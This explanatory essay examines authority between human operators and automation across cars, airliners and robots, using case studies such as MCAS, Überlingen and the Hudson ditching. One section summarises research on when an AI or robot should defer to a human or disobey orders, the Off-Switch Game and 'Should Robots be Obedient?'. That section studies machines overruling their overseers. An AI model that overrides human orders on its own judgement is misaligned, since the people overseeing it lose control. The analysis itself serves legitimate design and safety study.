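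American evidence is less favorable to the cars. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems. The institute looked at whether the systems monitored the driver's eyes and hands, how they escalated their warnings and what they did if the driver never responded. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings are based on design, so they don't measure how many crashes a better rating prevents.

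The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part, and it judged Tesla's checks that drivers were paying attention too weak for how freely they could use the system. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it.

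Ford's BlueCruise, which tracks the driver's gaze and lets her take her hands off the wheel, complicates the case for cameras. NHTSA began investigating it in April 2024 after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles, and widened the investigation in January 2025. Part of the concern was that the system has trouble detecting stationary vehicles at motorway speeds in the dark. Keeping the driver's eyes forward helps only if she can also see the hazard and react in time.

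European regulators have less evidence to work with. ETSC points out that American manufacturers must report crashes involving such systems to NHTSA, whereas the EU has no central agency that investigates them. At the January 2026 session, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of Regulation 171 before amending it again, and Norway's asked much the same. The head of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in earlier ones. The chair said safety data would be welcome. The cars may be safe, but countries were extending the rule before they had measured how well its main safeguard worked in use.

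### A look in the mirror as consent

Some BMWs use the driver's gaze as a command. The Highway Assistant, which BMW introduced in its 5 Series in 2023, can propose a lane change, for example to pass a slower vehicle, and the driver can accept by looking at the wing mirror on that side. Under Regulation 171, this is a driver-confirmed manoeuvre. The car must display the proposal, give the driver time to respond and stay in its lane if she does not confirm. The regulation's general requirements do not specify how the driver must confirm.

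As a way to give the car permission, a mirror look has one clear advantage over a button. A driver can press a button without checking the lane, but looking in the mirror is a check that a careful driver would make anyway.

Drivers often check their mirrors, so if the car treats a glance at the mirror as a yes, they can accept a lane change by accident. Suppose a driver checks this mirror at random moments, once every ten seconds on average, and the car waits five seconds for an answer. The chance of a routine check in that time is 39%. If she wants 60% of the proposed lane changes and looks at the mirror in 95% of those cases, she will accept 57% of all proposals on purpose and about 16% by accident. More than one in five of the lane changes she accepts will be ones she didn't want.

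If the car required a longer look, so that only a quarter of her routine checks qualified, the unwanted share would drop to about 8%, but she would have to keep her eyes off the road ahead for longer. The real share could also be higher, because the proposal itself gives her a reason to look. A driver who wonders whether there is room to overtake will check the mirror before she decides, and the car can't distinguish considering the proposal from accepting it.

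A look in the mirror also doesn't show that the driver saw what was there. In junction experiments by Robbins and colleagues, some drivers looked at a motorcycle and failed to report it seconds later. Under Regulation 171, the car therefore may not start a lane change, even after the driver confirms it, unless the target lane is clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. The car normally has to indicate for at least three seconds first, which also gives the driver time to cancel.

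With those protections, an unwanted lane change is usually just an annoyance, and a look may be enough to show consent. A look would be a poor way to authorise anything the driver couldn't easily reverse. A safer design would require the driver to look, to show that they have checked, and then press the indicator stalk to confirm the decision. This would lose some of the convenience BMW wanted.

The newer amendments no longer require the driver's consent, so the question matters less. When the car starts a manoeuvre by itself, it only has to give the driver enough notice to react, if possible at least three seconds. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from level 5, where the human approves the action, to level 6, where she has a limited time to veto it. Her gaze then matters only as a sign that she is able to object.

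### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

ETSC objects to hands-off driving mainly because a camera can't detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it. The test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues supports this, since some drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

Visible distraction is so common that there is a good argument for putting cameras in cars even if they detect nothing else. Cao and colleagues cite large studies of everyday driving in which about 80% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes involved inattention in the preceding three seconds, though a camera would not have detected all of it. But passing the camera's check does not show that a driver is ready to take over.

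Gaze also gives some evidence of a wandering mind. The Commission's background review describes Percentage Road Centre, the share of a minute in which gaze stays within 8 degrees of the centre of the road. A low value suggests that the driver is looking at something else. A very high value can mean that the driver is lost in thought and has stopped checking the mirrors, a pattern associated with a higher risk of crashing on the test track. But an alert driver on an empty, straight road may also look mostly ahead, so a warning based on this measure alone would often be wrong. The EU rule allows but doesn't require manufacturers to add warnings for mental distraction.

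The car can also ask the driver to steer or press a button. Regulation 171 requires a way to judge whether she is still engaged, such as a drowsiness check, if she has given no input for a long time. Complying with a request would show that she can respond, although people can answer a familiar prompt without thinking about the traffic. If she keeps her hands on the wheel and does some of the steering, the car can test her engagement continuously. Hands-off driving removes that test, so the car has to rely on its camera to judge engagement, the judgement for which the camera provides the least evidence.

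## Who has the final authority

Suppose a car's camera has classified the driver as inattentive, but she then looks up from her phone and steers left to overtake, just as the car steers right to avoid a motorcycle in the left lane. Authority is the right to decide whose command prevails in such a conflict, and a designer or regulator has to assign it in advance.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

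Authority is easy to confuse with ability, control and responsibility. The table separates the four for a driver whose car is steering itself on a motorway under UN Regulation 171.

| Concept | Question | In the self-steering car |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Who has the skill, information and time to do the task? | Both, unless something happens too fast for the driver or confuses the sensors |
| Authority | Whose decision prevails? | The driver's, since she can take over the steering |
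| Control | Who is moving the machine? | Mostly the car |
| Responsibility | Who has to answer for the result? | The driver |

Suppose the car is heading for a stationary lorry that its sensors have missed, and the lorry comes into view one second before the crash. The driver is responsible and has the authority to take the wheel, but the car is in control. One second is too short for most people to see the danger, realise that the car won't react and steer away, so she has authority that she is unable to exercise.

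One design rule for avoiding such cases is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than their authority and ability can support. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate the same concepts to when people have meaningful control of a machine.

The right to steer is also separate from the right to decide who steers. In Air-Guardian, the software alone decides when the pilot loses control. In HAVEit, an EU research project on automated driving, the car could usually suggest a new division of control, but only the driver could make the change. In an emergency the car could take over by itself, though the driver could still take control back. Letting the driver do so broke the rule about ability, because the car took over when the driver could not react in time. The designers accepted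 this because the law required that drivers always be able to override the car.

### Hard and soft limits

Airline pilots have decades of experience with software that can block a human command. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers also provide envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, bank, pitch and load. Airbus and Boeing both use it, but they differ on what should happen when a pilot keeps trying to exceed a limit.

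Airbus puts hard limits on the pilot's control. In the normal mode of an A320, called normal law, a pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g. She also can't stall the aircraft, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Hudson ditching, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). After certain failures, the aircraft switches to control laws with less protection.

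Boeing uses soft limits on its 777 and 787. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the software pushes the control wheel back towards level, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. In the terms used earlier for interventions, Boeing's software resists the pilot's command, whereas Airbus's limits it.

A hard limit helps a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. She can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the wing can produce, without having to feel for the point where it stalls. A soft limit lets her exceed it, which she may have good reason to do. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled about 5 g in recovering, twice what the Airbus software allows. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. The case supports both sides, however, because an Airbus in normal law might never have entered the dive.

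Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too large. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure this angle froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The stall protection lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. Boeing has not always kept to its own principle. Software on the 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down while pilots tried to raise it.

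Accident rates can't show which approach is safer. Modern airliners from both makers rarely crash, and they differ in many other ways.

### The Hudson ditching

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Below 100 feet, the captain pulled the stick further and further back to raise the nose and slow the descent before touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare. He held the stick at its stop for the last 50 feet. The aircraft was flying so slowly that its angle-of-attack protection had been active since 150 feet, and the NTSB found that the software reduced the effect of his command. The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees, below the limit of 17.5.

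The hard limit therefore didn't stop the captain, because he never reached it. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes a technical account that attributes the effect to a damping term in the software. The term counteracts the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back. Damping is useful at altitude, but an aircraft 50 feet above a river will touch down before it can oscillate.

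According to the same account, the aircraft was descending at 750 feet a minute when it hit the water. That is 12.5 feet a second, compared with the 3.5 that Airbus had assumed when it certified the A320 for ditching. The impact tore open the rear fuselage.

FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB is more favourable to the software, noting that the captain could pull fully back without risking a stall. It concludes that the aircraft gave its maximum performance for its weight and configuration. This is hard to reconcile with the unused 3.5 degrees, unless the NTSB means the maximum the software permitted.

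With soft limits, the captain might have used those degrees to land more gently, or he might have stalled just above the water and hit it harder. He would have had only seconds to judge the difference. In simulator tests, pilots who knew that both engines would fail met the intended touchdown conditions only once in 12 attempts. The NTSB also notes that a higher speed during the descent would have allowed a better flare, so the protection was only part of the problem.

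The case gives stronger evidence about what pilots need to know. Airbus did not teach them that the protection could weaken their commands. The main sign that it was active was a black and amber strip on the airspeed scale, which the captain could easily miss in an emergency. The aircraft also had a spoken low-speed warning, but 15 alerts about the approaching ground probably suppressed it. The NTSB recommended training pilots about the effect and did not ask Airbus to remove it.

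### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate these orders, known as resolution advisories, but the pilots have to carry them out.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. The times below come from the German investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

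| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
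| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the aircraft keeps descending | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight had pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then made matters worse by telling the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

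Either order to descend would have prevented the collision if the other aircraft had stayed level. The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed about that far below the Tupolev. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below it by a similar margin. The aircraft collided only because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS, much as the drone hits a tree because the operator and copilot choose opposite ways around it.

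TCAS deserves precedence over a controller even if its decisions are no better, because two crews have to move in opposite directions within seconds and TCAS coordinates its orders to both. The controller learns what TCAS has ordered only when a crew tells him, and the Boeing's crew did so 13 seconds before the impact.

The BFU lists the inconsistency of the rules then in force among the causes, along with the controller's late reaction, the crew's descent against the TCAS order and the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night. Under one provision, pilots were to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. German guidance allowed them to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft, but never to manoeuvre against the advisory. The Tupolev's manual instructed crews to follow advisories, but also described obeying controllers as one of the most important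 ways to avoid a collision.

Aviation authorities already knew about the danger. Before the collision, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol had prepared a safety notice, *ACAS Bulletin* (Law, 2002), that included an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the TCAS order.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol's position after the investigation was that TCAS advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website, says that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, now also puts TCAS ahead of controllers. TCAS therefore has authority over the climb or descent but not control, since a pilot still has to move the stick. The BFU quotes a 2001 American advisory document,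 which says that a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility" for the safety of the flight.

### The argument for human final authority

US aviation rules make the pilot in command both directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Many people think the same should hold for any operator who works with a copilot. Their argument has three premises:

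1. The operator knows more about the situation than the copilot does.
2. The operator bears the responsibility, and it is unfair to blame someone for a decision she could not change.
3. The operator can correct the copilot when it makes a mistake.

The human operator often does know more than the automation. The captain of Flight 1549 knew that he was about to land on a river, while the damping term in the flight control software worked as it would have at altitude. But at Überlingen, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, had better information than either the controller or the Tupolev's crew about where each aircraft was heading. Final authority should depend on who has better information about the decision at hand, which can differ from who knows more about the flight.

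The premise about correction holds only if the operator is conscious and has enough time. An F-16 pilot who has passed out can't correct anything, which is why the automatic ground collision avoidance described earlier saves lives. A conscious operator may also panic. A driver who stamps on the accelerator, thinking it is the brake, gives a forceful command for the opposite of what she wants. This is a weakness of soft limits, which an operator can override by pushing hard enough, even in a panic.

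Malice is harder to guard against. In March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and used the autopilot to fly the aircraft into a mountain, killing 150 people. Envelope protection did not stop him, because a steady descent stays within the limits it enforces. To refuse such a command, software would need authority over where the aircraft goes, not just how it flies. A software fault or a hacker could then override an honest crew.

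The premise about responsibility shows only that authority and responsibility should go together, and a legislature can achieve that by moving the responsibility. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars approved to drive themselves. While the car is driving, the person behind the wheel is immune from prosecution for most offences that result from how it drives.

The argument therefore supports human authority as a default, with exceptions. An exception is easiest to justify when designers can define the danger in advance, the operator is unlikely to deal with it in time, and the machine has proved reliable at that decision. TCAS and the F-16's system come close to meeting these conditions, though the F-16 pilot can still override the system. Air-Guardian does not meet the first condition, because a difference between two attention maps is not a defined danger.

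The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) recommends a similar division for air taxis. Regulators and operators would specify which decisions the machine may make, which need human confirmation, and which it may make alone in an emergency, with a review afterwards.

### When a machine should defer

The premises about knowledge and correction also have a mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot is uncertain about U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the advantage of letting her decide is

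Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's belief about U. The robot should defer when Δ is positive.

Suppose a copilot estimates that an emergency manoeuvre has an 80% chance of being worth 10 units and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Acting immediately is worth 4 units on average. Asking an operator who always judged correctly would be worth 8, because she would allow only the good manoeuvres. If she misjudges good and harmful manoeuvres at the same rate, e, asking is worth 8 − 12e. The copilot should therefore ask if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

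If the copilot is 98% sure that the manoeuvre is good, acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it should ask only if the operator is wrong less than about 4% of the time. As the copilot becomes more certain, the operator must be more accurate for deference to make sense.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

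Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her overruling being informed, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss her overruling would cause if it were random, like a power cut. The paper's example of someone who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, since the car's task is clear and the child's decisions contain little information about how well the car is driving.

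The result depends on how accurate the copilot's confidence is. If the copilot is 98% sure when it should be only 80% sure, and the operator is wrong 10% of the time, it acts without asking and gets an average payoff of 4. Asking her would have yielded 6.8. A designer could make the copilot less certain, but too much uncertainty prevents it from choosing useful actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem grows with the number of options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes this tradeoff.

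The game also has no penalty for waiting, which is unrealistic for a moving vehicle. In the example with 80% confidence, if the delay lowers the payoff by more than 4 units, acting is better than asking even a perfect operator. This quantifies the objection about time and explains why a copilot might reasonably defer to the operator about a route but not about a collision.

### Obeying orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person values from her orders. The value of each option depends on its features, such as speed or safety, and on how much she cares about each feature. The robot estimates these preferences from all her orders so far, then takes the option that best fits them, even if she has just ordered a different one.

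If a person sometimes makes mistakes and a robot has a correct model of her, a robot that makes the best use of that model does better on average than one that always obeys. The whole advantage comes from disobeying, since an obedient robot can never improve on her orders. In simulations with ten options and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders.

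Milli and colleagues then gave the robot incorrect models.

| Error in the robot's model | Effect |
|---|---|
| It lacks a feature that the person cares about | The robot obeys too little and can do worse than if it always obeyed |
| It includes irrelevant features | The robot obeys more than it would with a correct model, but still does better than if it always obeyed |
| It misjudges how often she makes mistakes | No effect if the robot uses a maximum-likelihood estimate, but the theoretically optimal robot can choose differently |

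A maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of preferences that would make the operator's past orders most probable, with no prior assumption about what people want. A robot that uses this estimate will follow the operator's first order as long as some set of preferences could justify it.

Suppose an operator steers a full cup of hot tea the long way round a laptop. If the copilot's model covers only speed and distance, the copilot treats the detour as a mistake and pulls the cup back over the laptop. The operator knows that a spill could ruin the laptop, but the model can't represent that risk. Such knowledge is the strongest reason for the copilot to obey the operator, because no designer can list everything an operator might care about.

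Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A robot with a complete model would nearly always have followed the order. If the robot often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the test removed much of the harm from missing features.

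"Should Robots be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until the models are better. It also notes that assistive teleoperation, including the methods of Dragan and Srinivasa and of Javdani and colleagues, assumes from the start that the robot should assist.

The evidence is limited to theorems and simulations in which each step is independent of the next, so a bad order never leads to a worse situation later. Both papers assume that human and robot want the same outcome, which excludes malice. Neither assigns value to being in charge, although some participants in the blending experiments preferred slower assistance that left them feeling more in control.

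### Who answers for the result

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

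The driver was partly to blame, since someone watching the road could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had made one person's attention the main safeguard, and people who supervise reliable automation often stop paying attention. The World Economic Forum article describes the wider problem that someone can be formally responsible for an automated decision without having had the time, information or technical means to change it.

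In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that doesn't require anyone to be steering. Its first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Its second, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

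By this standard, an F-16 that pulls up while its pilot is unconscious can be under meaningful human control. It responds to a reason that the pilot and the air force share, and engineers and commanders understand what it does. A driver with her hand near the wheel may have less of this control if the car doesn't respond to what matters and she doesn't understand its limits. In the Hudson landing, tracking failed slightly because the software did not respond to the captain's reason for pulling back.

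This account explains why giving the operator an override isn't enough, but it doesn't specify how closely a system must track human reasons or how to measure this. Its tracing condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with a well-informed engineer while a court still blames the driver. The account therefore has to be combined with rules about who pays and who faces prosecution.

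### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems into levels, set out in its 2023 roadmap, based partly on how much authority the human keeps.

| Level | Type | Division of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The system provides information and the human decides |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The system supports a choice that the human makes |
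| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | The system carries out tasks under the human's direction |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Both work towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what |
| 3A | Advanced automation | The system decides and acts, but a human can override it |
| 3B | Advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and no human can override it |

EASA calls Level 2 human-AI teaming, and a copilot that blends its steering with the pilot's would probably belong there. Level 3B would give a machine final authority, for example to keep an aircraft safe after its link to a human supervisor fails.

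These levels do not yet have binding rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, covering systems at levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA extended its non-binding guidance to level 3 in June 2026, but developers are keeping to the lower levels. One cockpit system that EASA selected for a demonstration in September compares options for the crew, and its maker stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

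Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the article doesn't create an absolute right to override the system.

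Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. When the European Commission writes new AI rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA's proposal is partly an attempt to do this for aviation. The Act excludes military systems altogether. It would apply more directly to the AI in a surgical robot, because the robot is a medical device, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

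Even where such a rule applies, the right to intervene may not be enough. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that handing a decision to a person is ineffective if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Aircraft also can't stop in mid-air, so a pilot who rejects the copilot's command needs another way to keep flying, which the rules will have to specify.

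## How an operator overrides a copilot

To override a copilot, an operator has to notice that it is intervening, understand what it is doing and know which action stops it. She also needs enough strength and time for that action, and the copilot has to stay overridden. Most of these conditions failed in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, where the software kept reactivating as the pilots tried to counter it.

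### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and further forward. According to the US regulator, the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing corrected the feel with software called MCAS. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It works only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and the original design relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

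Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, MCAS pushed the nose down once the flaps were up, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the trim scale in about ten seconds. The captain held his electric trim switch for five seconds to bring the nose back up, but this recovered only 0.9 of the 2.3 units. Releasing the switch also reset MCAS, which could push the nose down again five seconds later because the sensor still showed a high angle.

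A short correction therefore left the aircraft further out of trim after each cycle. The captain kept control for several minutes by trimming repeatedly, then handed over to the first officer without telling him about the repeated trimming. The next activation removed 2.0 units of trim, and the first officer restored only 0.2. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

| Condition | What happened on Flight 610 | What changed by 2020 |
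|---|---|---|
| Notice the intervention | The captain pulled back within two seconds, but the noise of a stall warning may have hidden the sound of the trim wheel turning | MCAS ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, so one bad sensor should not set it off |
| Understand it | The manuals and training left out MCAS, and the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on this aircraft | Pilots train on MCAS, and the alert is standard |
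| Know the action | Two cutout switches would have stopped the trim motor, but the crew didn't recognise the fault as one that called for them | Boeing added or revised eight procedures |
| Have the strength | The force on the column reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75 | MCAS stops while the column alone can still control the nose |
| Have the time | The captain first used the trim switch after about ten seconds, whereas Boeing had assumed a response within three | A monitor stops erroneous trim commands without waiting for the pilots |
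| Keep it overridden | Each use of the trim switch reset MCAS | MCAS activates once per high-angle event, and the trim switch can't reset it |

The pilots noticed the problem within seconds but took much longer to understand it. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They had discussed the sensor's replacement with an engineer and had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. Even so, they used the cutout switches only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. The fault didn't look like the one in the checklist, which described continuous stabilizer movement. MCAS moved the stabilizer, stopped, and started again after the pilots had trimmed.

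Boeing also disabled the most natural override while MCAS was operating. Pulling back on the control column of a 737 normally interrupts any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. Boeing had to disable this function because a pilot approaching a stall may be pulling back when MCAS is needed. Pulling back could mean either that the pilot was causing the stall or that she was trying to correct the software.

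Boeing largely did not test the assumptions behind MCAS. It first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so that two uncorrected activations could reach the nose-down stop. Its simulator tests of a false activation used only the 0.6-degree limit. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to fully correct each one with trim. As KNKT points out, a crew could also have stopped the repeated activations by not touching the trim switch, but few pilots would think of that while the nose was dropping.

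After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to instruct crews facing this fault to trim the nose up, then disconnect the trim motor if necessary and turn the trim wheel by hand. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that Ethiopian investigators found the pilots knew these instructions. The preliminary flight data indicate that the crew used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor, found that they couldn't trim by hand and apparently restored the electric power, after which MCAS activated again. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust throughout, and high speed makes the wheel harder to turn. By the end, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew could no longer counter MCAS with either the column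 or the trim switches.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crew. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the Ethiopian report gives one probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands. The American investigators wanted the crew's handling of the emergency listed too, and the NTSB (2022) published its comments after the final report left them out. Both positions are reasonable. The earlier Lion Air crew showed that pilots could survive the fault, but an airliner has to be safe with ordinary crews on bad days. The FAA adopted that standard for the redesign, requiring that safety after a stabilizer failure not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

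### Force, buttons and pedals

Most machines offer several ways to override the automation. The simplest is to push harder than the copilot. UN rules for lane-keeping systems limit the steering-wheel force a driver needs to override them to 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. The force on the Lion Air control column was roughly nine times that, although a pilot can pull a column with both arms.

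A low threshold makes it easy to override the copilot, including by accident. In 1994 the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy held the control wheel against the autopilot for about 30 seconds, which disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces that bank the aircraft. Only a light indicated the change, and the crew didn't notice it in time. All 75 people on board died. An override therefore needs a clear signal that it has taken effect, so that operators who trigger it by accident will know.

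A disconnect button is harder to trigger by accidentally leaning on the controls, and pilots practise using the one on their control wheel or stick. But it disconnects only the system it belongs to. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button would not have stopped MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was already off.

Drivers override a car's automation with the controls they would reach for anyway. Pressing the brake normally cancels adaptive cruise control, and turning the wheel firmly overrides automatic steering. In some cars, turning the wheel cancels the steering assistance but leaves the speed control on, so a driver who swerves and assumes she has full control may be surprised when the car accelerates.

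### Two pilots on two sidesticks

Airbus cockpits contain a very plain case of blending, in which both commands come from people. Each pilot has a sidestick, and if both move them at once, the computers add the two inputs:

u = u_left + u_right

The sum of the two pilots' inputs can't exceed the full movement of one stick. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, the aircraft responds as if a single pilot had pulled halfway back. Equal and opposite inputs cancel, as in linear blending. If both pilots pull halfway back at the same time, they command the maximum, whereas an average would command only half.

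To avoid this, either pilot can press a button that cuts out the other stick. A voice announces who has priority, and a red light comes on in front of the pilot who has lost it. If both press their buttons, the last to press gets priority. Holding the button for 40 seconds locks out the other stick, though its pilot can still reclaim control by pressing their own button. A permanent lockout on an Airbus would create a new danger, since either pilot might be the one who is confused or incapacitated.

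Air France Flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the flight software had switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot in the right seat pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and he kept making mostly nose-up inputs as it fell. At one point the pilot in the left seat announced that he was taking the controls and took priority. The other pilot took priority back almost immediately, without saying so. In the last minute of the flight, the recorder shows both pilots moving their sticks at the same time.

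Adding the inputs together did not cause this crash, because the aircraft had been stalled for more than two minutes by then. The separate sticks probably mattered more. They have no mechanical link, so the left-seat pilot couldn't feel that his colleague was holding the nose up, and an operator who doesn't know the copilot's input has little reason to override it. With linked control columns, his own column would have moved back too, giving him the kind of direct feedback that Abbink and colleagues recommend.

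### How long a takeover takes

Cars provide the best evidence on how long people need to take over from automation. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers. Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 seconds to nearly 20, and the overall average was about 2.7. At 120 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and 667 metres in 20.

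Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or tablet, when they were doing another visual task, and when the takeover request was only visual, without a sound or vibration. They were quicker if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, which suggests that many studies underestimate how slow a first real takeover would be. They were also quicker when the situation was urgent, so some of the long times reflect a choice not to hurry. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers facing no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

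A designer can't plan around the mean takeover time, because about half of drivers may be slower. The ten seconds' warning that Mercedes-Benz gives would cover most of the averages in the meta-analysis, but not every driver in those studies. The studies also usually measure only the time to the driver's first action. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control. A driver may therefore take the wheel within three seconds while still working out what is around her.

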